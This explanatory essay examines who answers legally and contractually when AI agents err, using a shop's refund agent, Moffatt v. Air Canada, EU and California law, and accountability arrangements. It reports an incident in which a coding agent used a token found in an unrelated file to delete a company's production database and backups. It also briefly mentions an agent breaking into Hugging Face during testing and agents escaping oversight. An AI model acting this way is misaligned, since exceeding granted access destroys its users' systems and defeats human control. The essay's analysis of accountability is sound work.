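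The customer who was refused a refund has the simplest case. The shop promised refunds on goods returned within 30 days, and it broke that promise whether a person, a program or nobody read her request. She does not normally have to show that anyone was careless to win a claim for breach of contract.

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. A court would look at much the same facts as a manager applying process accountability. However, courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. One exception is when somebody reasonably relied on a careless statement, which would help a customer who bought a coat only because the agent had promised she could return it after 60 days.

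Strict product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. It mostly covers injuries and property damage, so it would probably not help the shop recover its lost refunds from the developer, but it might help a warehouse worker if a defective AI system drove a forklift into him.

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the refund employee set up the agent carelessly and a customer has a claim as a result, the customer can sue the shop. The employee could be liable too, but claimants usually prefer to sue whoever has more money. English law allows an employer to recover its loss from a careless employee, though few employers try.

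The AI agent is not an employee, and it cannot commit a legal wrong because it is not a legal person. Some lawyers would extend employer liability to AI by analogy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) lists a 2020 article by Lior that compares AI with workers whose employers are liable for their wrongs. This would help victims, who would not have to find the human who made the mistake. But an employer normally pays only if the worker did something wrong, so courts would need a way to judge the AI's conduct. They might ask whether a human clerk who refused the same claim would have been careless.

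The law of agency concerns people who act for others. If a sales representative makes a deal that customers reasonably believe she has authority to make, the deal binds her company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of US agency law, excludes computer programs from its definition of an agent and treats them as tools of the people who use them. The result is often similar, since a shop that lets software make offers in its name can expect courts to hold it to those offers.

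The rule does not protect a customer who knows that the agent has made a mistake. The law generally lets people reclaim money they paid by mistake, so the shop could pursue the customers who received refunds without returning anything. Pursuing several dozen small claims would probably cost more than the shop recovered, so the shop would probably bear the loss and the employee would have to explain it.

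### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), also concerns a refund. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

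Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within a week, and spent months corresponding with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered only a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of the argument, although news reports often attribute it to Air Canada.

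Rivers ruled that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (His own figures support damages of C$670.88, but he made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares.)

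This reasoning applies well to the third kind of loss in the refund case. A customer who relied on the agent's promise could argue that the shop made the promise and should have made sure it was accurate.

However, the ruling carries little weight as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline relied on contract terms without producing them. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today concedes that it is not a court decision but calls it a useful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), presents it as a small step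 from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

The Air Canada case may not even be a step toward settling liability for AI agents, because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the airline could have written the wrong answer into a script. Rivers also did not examine how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, because the contradiction between the two parts of the website was enough to show a lack of reasonable care. If a company had tested a language model thoroughly and it still invented a policy, the company would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care.

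### California's ban on one defence

California has barred by statute the argument that Rivers rejected. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The threat was mostly hypothetical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledges that no defendant was known to have used this defence successfully. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, and it quotes a news report that attributes Rivers's words to the airline.

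Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. *AB 316*, a later analysis by the California Legislature, records that the bill was amended in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault, and claimants still have to prove their case. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

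If the refused customer sues the shop for negligence in California, the shop can't argue that the agent decided by itself. It can argue that her claim was invalid, or that the developer had broken the agent with a faulty update. It can also argue that no reasonable shop would have foreseen the refusal, though this sounds a lot like the defence the law bans.

An argument about foreseeability, by contrast, depends on what the shop could have known. A negligence claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. A shop that gave its agent a vague policy could therefore seldom defend itself with Matthias's point about unpredictability. But if the agent did something unlike anything such systems were known to do, the shop could still win, and the victim would bear the loss.

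### The EU treats software as a product

Liability under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not depend on whether a company was careless. The directive defines software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

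A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This counts against the defence of the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, who argued that the lift had changed its own settings.

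The executive in the lift would still get nothing, because he lost only a meeting. The directive compensates people for a limited range of harms:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property that a person uses at least partly in private life | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
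| Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for work, even partly, and data leaks |
| | Discrimination or invasion of privacy, by themselves |

The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It covers none of the losses in the refund case, because the shop is a company, not a natural person, and its customers lose only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the similar example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

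Where the directive applies, it makes claims much easier to prove. Suppose an AI agent controlling a flat's appliances leaves the oven on and burns the kitchen. The tenant would struggle to prove what was wrong with the software. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

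The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenant shows that a defect is likely. Similar presumptions help her show that the defect caused the fire. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

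One of the manufacturer's defences is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is the closest the directive comes to recognising Matthias's argument, but it doesn't help a company that merely failed to look, because the test is what anyone could have discovered. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. It also can't use contract terms to avoid liability to the injured person.

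A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a count by the law firm Reed Smith in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. The drafts also differed. For example, Finland planned to continue excluding the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany planned to keep the defence for most products.

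Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland has to meet the same deadline although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

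The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who is worse off because of the delay may have a claim against the state. But an injured Austrian could have a weaker case than an injured German until Austria passes its law.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

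In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have applied only to claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Because it built on national law, it could have helped with some losses that the product rules leave out, including harm from discrimination.

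The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. That act regulates how companies build and use AI and is not mainly a way for victims to get compensation. Parts of it are not yet in force.

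Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The example doesn't support her case well, because the product rules cover exploding chargers and will cover AI that causes similar damage. The stronger argument for a new law concerns harm to businesses and harm that occurs before a product goes on sale, and van Sparrentak wants her law to cover testing and development.

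The product rules would probably not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim was a company and OpenAI's agent was in an internal test. Hugging Face might be able to sue under ordinary national law, but it would usually have to prove carelessness without the presumptions that the withdrawn directive offered. Introducing an interview with Brando Benifei, another supporter of new rules, Jahangir (2026) says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate about responsibility during testing. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

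### When the law protects the person who delegates

These laws determine whom a victim can sue, but most of them do not free the person who handed over the task from responsibility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does, for cars that can drive themselves safely on at least some journeys without anyone watching the road. The government must first authorise the car, and the company behind it must take on legal duties for how it drives.

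When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge them with offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. The regulator can instead fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its managers can also commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. Under an earlier act from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured in a crash and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

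The user-in-charge must still stay fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance and whether children wear seat belts. If the car asks them to take over, they lose their protection once the handover time runs out. This leaves a small moral crumple zone, because a person who has been watching a film may drive badly in the first minute after taking over. The requirement for adequate warning makes this zone much smaller than the one the pilots of Flight 447 were in.

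It would be hard to give the refund employee the same protection. A car has a switch that shows who was driving, a regulator has tested the feature, and one company has accepted responsibility for it. Nobody has officially tested the refund agent on the shop's policy, and the employee's typed instructions define its task. If the law protected her, she would have less reason to write them carefully. Protection makes more sense when somebody else has checked that the machine can do the job.

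### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes the "canine agentic framework," a Harvard proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. The framework would classify AI systems partly by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. It borrows from medieval English law, which treated animals differently according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner.

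| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

Liability for AI agents can be compared to how people deal with different animals. The owners of AI "Pomeranians" fix mistakes and compensate victims. The owners of AI "pit bulls" do the same but are regulated more closely. Society mostly tolerates AI "foxes", though someone who deliberately releases a malicious model, or is extremely careless, could still be liable. Medieval people killed wolves, which suggests that the authorities should shut down AI "wolves" or keep them from arising.

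Under the scheme, the refund agent would count as a Pomeranian, so the shop would have to compensate the wronged customers. That result is sensible, but ordinary law already requires it. The scheme also does not settle how the shop and the developer should split the cost, or whether an owner who took every reasonable precaution should still pay.

Risk also depends on what a system is used for. New York's MyCity chatbot is one of the framework's Pomeranians, yet it told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and fire employees who reported sexual harassment. Mistakes like these can seriously harm people who never used the chatbot. The same model could be harmless drafting menus but dangerous controlling payments, so regulators would have to classify each use and reclassify it whenever someone connected a new tool.

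Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agent's owner is known, so it was more like a pit bull that escaped because its owner left the gate open. If losing control of a system made it ownerless, the most careless developers would benefit. The law could avoid this by holding the last owner responsible for the escape, which is a reason to classify agents by who released them rather than who controls them now.

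Another rule from old animal law may be more useful. The keeper of a tame animal was often liable without further proof of carelessness if he knew that particular animal was dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would bear more responsibility once it had seen a model break into a real system. Unlike separate animals, copies of a model share the same training, so one copy's bad behaviour could count as a warning about all of them.

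### Making the AI itself a legal person

Another proposal is to make the AI agent itself liable. This would require legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Companies have legal personhood although they have no minds, so a legislature could give it to an AI without deciding whether the AI is morally responsible. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

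The main objection to legal personhood is that a customer who wins a case against the refund agent gains nothing if the agent has no money. A legislature could require each agent to hold funds, but the shop or the developer would have to supply them and might prefer to supply as little as possible. The agent could then absorb claims against these companies, as a poorly funded subsidiary can for its parent. The California Senate committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who does not want those who profit from AI to avoid liability for the harm it does.

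Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that the law could treat AI agents as objects at first, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. For now, he holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible. He bases his argument on Promise Theory, which models a system as independent parts that can make promises only about themselves. He argues that whoever receives an output can refuse it, so responsibility moves "downstream" from the company that provides the language model to the agent that acts on its answers, and to the people who own and use the agent.

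This reasonably describes the refund employee's choice to connect the agent to the payment system. It is less convincing as a rule for compensation, because the person furthest downstream often knows least about how the system works and may have no realistic way to refuse its output. Burgess also thinks that terms and conditions make the user responsible for safe use, except where there are serious bugs. But the EU's product rules do not let a manufacturer use such terms against an injured person.

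### Whether changing who pays changes who delegates

Lawmakers have made different predictions about how liability rules will affect the use of AI. In the recitals to its revised product liability rules, the EU predicts that the rules will encourage people to take up new technology, because they give businesses more legal certainty and victims the same protection whatever the technology. The legislator who introduced AB 316 expected it to encourage "careful vetting of AI products before they are used", which could mean that companies delegate less, or just more carefully.

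In theory, moving liability between two companies that deal with each other may not change delegation much. In the earlier calculation, the better agent's errors cost the shop an average of 3 per claim. If the law made the developer pay for these errors, the developer would have to charge about 3 more per claim to cover them. Delegation would still cost the shop about 3 per claim, compared with 7 for handling claims by hand.

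Shifting liability from the shop to the developer would give the developer more reason to make the agent accurate and the shop less reason to check its work. If the shop knows much more about its own returns than the developer does, errors could become more frequent.

Liability should have a larger effect on delegation if the loss previously fell on outsiders. Suppose a shop's AI agent refuses valid refund claims and most of the customers give up. The shop does not pay for those mistakes, so the agent looks cheaper than it is. A law that made the shop pay would make delegation less attractive, as it should. The effect would also depend on enforcement, since a customer who gives up on a $30 refund is unlikely to sue.

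The employee's own decision to use the AI may respond even less to a change in the law, because she does not pay in either case. The change affects her only if it alters how her manager treats her. A manager who can recover the money from the developer might be more forgiving, or might resent the work of recovering it. The physician-liability models predict larger effects partly because they assume that the person who decides to use the AI also bears the liability.

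There is little direct evidence, because none of the experiments discussed so far changed who was legally liable and then measured whether people delegated to an AI. The colonoscopy surveys and the interviews with Jordanian clinicians recorded what people said about legal risk, not what they did. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the prospect of punishment changed how many people delegated, but the punishment came from other players, not a court.

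Research on malpractice law shows that legal pressure can change what professionals do. Kessler and McClellan found in 1996 that when US states adopted reforms that directly reduced malpractice pressure on doctors, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering some care to protect themselves from lawsuits. Because they were deciding how much care to provide rather than whether to delegate a decision to a machine, the result does not show whether liability would increase or reduce delegation to AI.

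Britain's self-driving cars may provide a better test. In 2025, the government aimed to bring the Automated Vehicles Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Researchers could then compare how often people use features that carry legal protection with how often they use similar driver-assistance features that leave them responsible. They would need to account for the protected features also being safer and more relaxing, as they should be. They could do this by telling a random half of new owners about the protection when they collect the car, since many probably won't know it exists.

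## Contracts, records and insurance that make someone answerable

A shop can settle much of the question of who answers for its AI agent before the agent handles its first claim, without waiting for a court to decide. It can do so with some mix of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Who becomes answerable | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The person on the form | Time to learn about and supervise the agent | The owner has no power over the agent |
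| Limited permissions | Whoever grants the access | Some valid tasks go back to staff | The agent finds access that nobody meant to give it |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The approver | Delay and staff time | The approver stops reading |
| Logs | Whoever gave the instruction | Storage, privacy and time to read them | People read them only after the harm |
| Signed payment authorisation | Whoever signs it | Effort to set and update limits | A wrong payment can still fall within the limit |
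| Vendor indemnity | The vendor, up to a cap | A higher price | The cap is low or the loss falls outside the terms |
| Insurance | The insurer pays, but the shop still answers to customers | Premiums and the deductible | The policy excludes the loss |

### A named owner

The trade column *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* (Enterprise AI World) recommends that each agent have a named owner who is accountable for its behaviour as well as its benefits. In the refund case, the company would then know in advance whether the employee, her manager or the IT department had to explain the missing money. At many companies this is probably unclear. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that studies gave a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

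In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of experts about the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog article, 21 of the 29 experts who responded (72%) agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, said that calling agents autonomous decision makers enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore worried that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility.

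Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that treating agents this way does not necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not do it for high-stakes decisions but thought it could be fine elsewhere.

The vote is hard to interpret because the statement is ambiguous. Treating an agent as an autonomous decision maker could mean holding it responsible, which few people would defend, or just letting it act without approval, as the refund employee did. Walsh's answer makes most sense under the second interpretation.

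The article about the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developer and the deployer, so that responsibility is shared. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, since a company can name someone on a form much more easily than it can organise shared responsibility.

The main objection to named owners is that they may only absorb blame. If the shop names the employee as the agent's owner but doesn't show her its error rate or let her switch it off, it has put her in a moral crumple zone before anything has gone wrong. SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where companies expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. When workers couldn't keep learning from the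 people who heard their explanations, having to defend the AI often turned into pressure to agree with it.

The usual reply is that the role must come with authority and information. Deloitte argues that traditional charts of who is responsible for what assume fixed authority, and that work with AI also needs rights to override the system and clear ways to escalate problems. For the refund employee, this would mean being able to pause the agent without asking anyone and seeing how many of its refunds turn out to be wrong. She would also need time to check and a real chance to decline the role.

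This probably won't remove the objection completely, because even a well-equipped owner can't inspect the model or stop the developer from releasing a faulty update.

It therefore seems fairer for her to answer for the instructions, access and checks she controls, and for the developer to answer for the model. Separate duties may also work better than equal shares of one duty. In Liu and Wu's trial, the physicians who shared responsibility with the AI's developers judged their own accuracy poorly.

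### Permissions and approval

The owner has less to answer for if the agent can't do much damage. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, recounts that the founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service.

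Telling an agent where to work is not enough if it can find credentials for other systems. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that when a machine deletes a production system, it does so because humans defined its permissions and authorised its deployment. Calling the machine autonomous hides those choices. They are mostly right, but people also grant access without realising it, for example by leaving a token in a file. Someone who does this may be answerable for carelessness, even though they never chose to let an agent delete anything.

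The shop could let its agent pay refunds only when the warehouse has recorded a returned parcel. This would have blocked every wrong refund in the original example. But honest customers whose parcels got lost would have to wait for a member of staff.

Approval is more flexible, because a person can consider unusual cases. But an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that approval breaks down when dozens of agents make hundreds of decisions an hour. The queue grows, and tired reviewers approve actions they haven't verified. They are still answerable for the results, so approval can create a crumple zone too.

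Making more actions reversible can reduce the number of approvals. If the shop held each refund for a day, the warehouse could update its records and the employee could cancel the doubtful payments. Customers would get their money a day later, but she would not have to approve every claim.

### Logs and payment authorisations

An owner also needs to find out what the agent did and why. A useful log of a refund would include the employee's instructions to the agent at the time, the customer's claim, the records the agent consulted, and the payment. The log could protect her if the agent ignored a clear instruction, or count against her if she told it to accept any tracking number.

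Many companies doubt that they could reconstruct an incident in this way. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, Stojan (2026) reports a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose also found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate included no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. This could matter to the shop if customers start using their own agents to claim refunds, because its log might not show who had made a false claim. Arkose has a commercial interest in these problems, so its figures call for some caution.

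Logs also can't stop an agent while it is acting. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) states that "an investigation completed in 2027 cannot undo what happened in 2025." A log can include the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so the log is better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it.

AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed permissions to spend money on someone's behalf. A signed mandate is a record that makes it hard for the signer to deny having given permission, and its budget limits how much the agent can lose. But Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 does not check whether the agent did the task well. It also has no built-in way to hold the money until someone has checked the work, or to get it back afterwards.

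A spending limit works less well for refunds than for a single purchase. If the shop normally pays $5,000 of valid refunds a day, the limit has to be at least that high, so on a quiet day the shop could pay many wrong refunds without exceeding it. A separate, much lower limit for refunds without a warehouse record would be more useful.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

In a February 2026 paper, Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind try to combine many of these arrangements into one system. They define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It also requires clear roles, boundaries and intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust.

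How much authority an agent gets depends on the task and the agent's record. For routine work that is easy to undo, a trusted agent can have standing permission. For high-stakes work, it gets access only for as long as the task takes, and sometimes needs a human's approval. If its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels its access.

Transferring accountability to an AI agent seems odd, since nobody can fine or shame it. Under the proposal, an agent with a bad record instead gets less freedom and less work, and it may have to put down a deposit that it loses if it fails. In practice, the company behind the agent would provide the deposit, so the company, rather than the agent, would have a reason to care about failure.

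In the researchers' "contract-first decomposition", a delegator decides before work begins whether someone can verify the result, and splits the task into smaller parts if no one can. For example, "Decide whether this claim is valid" is hard to verify, but "Find out whether the warehouse received parcel 4417 within 30 days" is much easier. A person may need to look at the coat to tell whether the customer has worn it.

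Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify finished work:

- The delegator can inspect the result directly.
- A trusted third party, such as an auditor, can inspect it.
- The agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program correctly.
- Several agents can judge the result independently, with a reward for those who agree with the majority.

The last two have weaknesses. A proof that the program ran correctly is no help if the program counts a scanned label as a return. A majority of agents can also be wrong, particularly if they all use the same underlying model.

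Once the delegator accepts the work, the agent receives a signed receipt and its payment. The delegator can challenge the result during a fixed period by putting down a matching deposit, and a panel of humans or AI agents settles any dispute that software can't. An error found after this period affects only the agent's reputation. That would be a poor arrangement for the shop if it counts its stock monthly and the period lasts a week.

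### One refund through three agents

The researchers warn that long chains of delegation can create an "accountability vacuum", because the person at the start can't realistically audit every agent further down. They propose that each party answer for everything it passes on.

Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund on a coat. The shop's agent asks a logistics company's agent whether the coat has come back, and that agent asks the courier's agent. The courier scanned the return label on Monday, but the parcel never reached the warehouse. The courier's agent correctly reports the scan. The logistics company's agent takes this to mean the coat is back, and sends the shop a signed confirmation with the courier's signed report attached. The shop's agent checks both signatures and pays the refund.

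All the signatures are valid, but the shop has paid for a coat it doesn't have. Under the proposal, the shop can hold the logistics company liable, even if that company blames the courier. The logistics company has to compensate the shop and then try to recover the money under its own contract with the courier. Since the courier promised only to report scans, and did so accurately, the logistics company would probably bear the loss. If the shop's contract had required only the latest tracking status, the shop would bear the loss.

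The records make it easy to see where the misunderstanding happened, which is an improvement on the refund case. But the contracts still determine who pays, and few companies would pursue an $80 claim under even one of them.

For riskier steps, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. If 3% of the logistics company's confirmations are wrong, accepting liability for an $80 refund would cost it $2.40 on average, and it would presumably charge the shop at least that much. If its agent stops and asks every time, the employee is back to approving refunds by hand. A firebreak also depends on the company's ability to pay, since a small firm could accept liability for thousands of refunds and then go bankrupt.

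The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so nobody has shown that the whole system works. The researchers admit that verification takes time and computing power, and suggest skipping most of it for short, low-risk tasks. They also worry that poorer users could end up relying on unchecked agents because they can't afford checked ones, so they would make some checks compulsory for certain kinds of task, including financial transactions.

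### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The shop could ask the software company to indemnify it for any refund the agent pays in violation of the shop's policy. The software company would probably resist, because it doesn't control how the shop writes its policy. *Insights Week 12 · 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Praesum, reports that the major AI vendors considerably limit their own liability in their contracts.

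Even if the software company agreed to the indemnity, the shop might not recover much. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 40 customers $100 each, and the contract caps the company's liability at a year's fees. If the shop pays $150 a month, it can recover at most $1,800 of its $4,000 loss. It may recover nothing if the company shows that the instructions never defined a return.

Insurance spreads the loss more widely, but whether it covers an AI agent's mistake depends on the policy's wording. Ordinary general liability insurance mainly covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. It would not normally cover mistaken refunds, whether a person or an AI agent issued them.

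Other common policies fit the refund case only partly. Cyber insurance mostly covers attacks and data breaches, and crime insurance covers theft and fraud. The shop might have a claim if customers deliberately deceived the agent, but probably not if the agent misread the refund policy. Professional liability insurance usually covers claims by clients over mistakes in a service, so it is more likely to help the software company than the shop.

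An insurer could also offer cover for an agent that performs worse than expected. The policy would have to state the expected error rate. If the shop and the insurer agreed on 3%, the policy could pay when the rate rose to 10%, but the shop would still bear the losses from the ordinary 3%. The insurer would want to test the agent first, and the test might be as valuable to the shop as the cover.

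Praesum says a company that uses AI agents without a formal framework for their decisions is taking an "uninsurable" risk. That seems too strong as a general claim, but an insurer can't easily price a risk if the company doesn't know what its agents are allowed to do. In early 2026, Praesum spoke with Dutch organisations that were using agents, and none had a formal policy on what the agents were allowed to do.

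Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer bear the first part of each loss. With a $5,000 deductible, the shop would get nothing for its $4,000 of wrong refunds, and the employee would still have to explain them to her manager.

### Whether these arrangements encourage delegation

None of the studies discussed so far tested whether these arrangements make people more willing to delegate to AI. The closest evidence is what people say they want. Many US adults preferred AI to do much of a task while a human approved or oversaw the work, and several clinicians in Jordan wanted legal protection for relying on a tested system in good faith.

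Companies expect to delegate more to AI. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a global study in which 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected that share to reach 35% within three years. Better or cheaper AI could explain the expected increase without any change in who is answerable for its failures.

In theory, the arrangements should affect the refund employee's choice in different ways. A low payment limit makes the worst possible mistake smaller, so it should reduce the blame she expects. Insurance would help her only if it paid out and her manager cared mainly about the money. A log might reassure her that she could prove what she had told the agent to do. But it might also discourage her from using the agent, since participants in Almog's experiment used AI less when they expected someone to review how much they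 relied on it.

Naming an employee as an agent's owner could easily make her less willing to delegate, because she could no longer expect to blame the agent. The extra exposure might be offset if the role gave her the power to prevent the agent's mistakes. So a shop that wants its staff to use agents should probably set the agents' payment limits before it asks anyone to sign as an owner.
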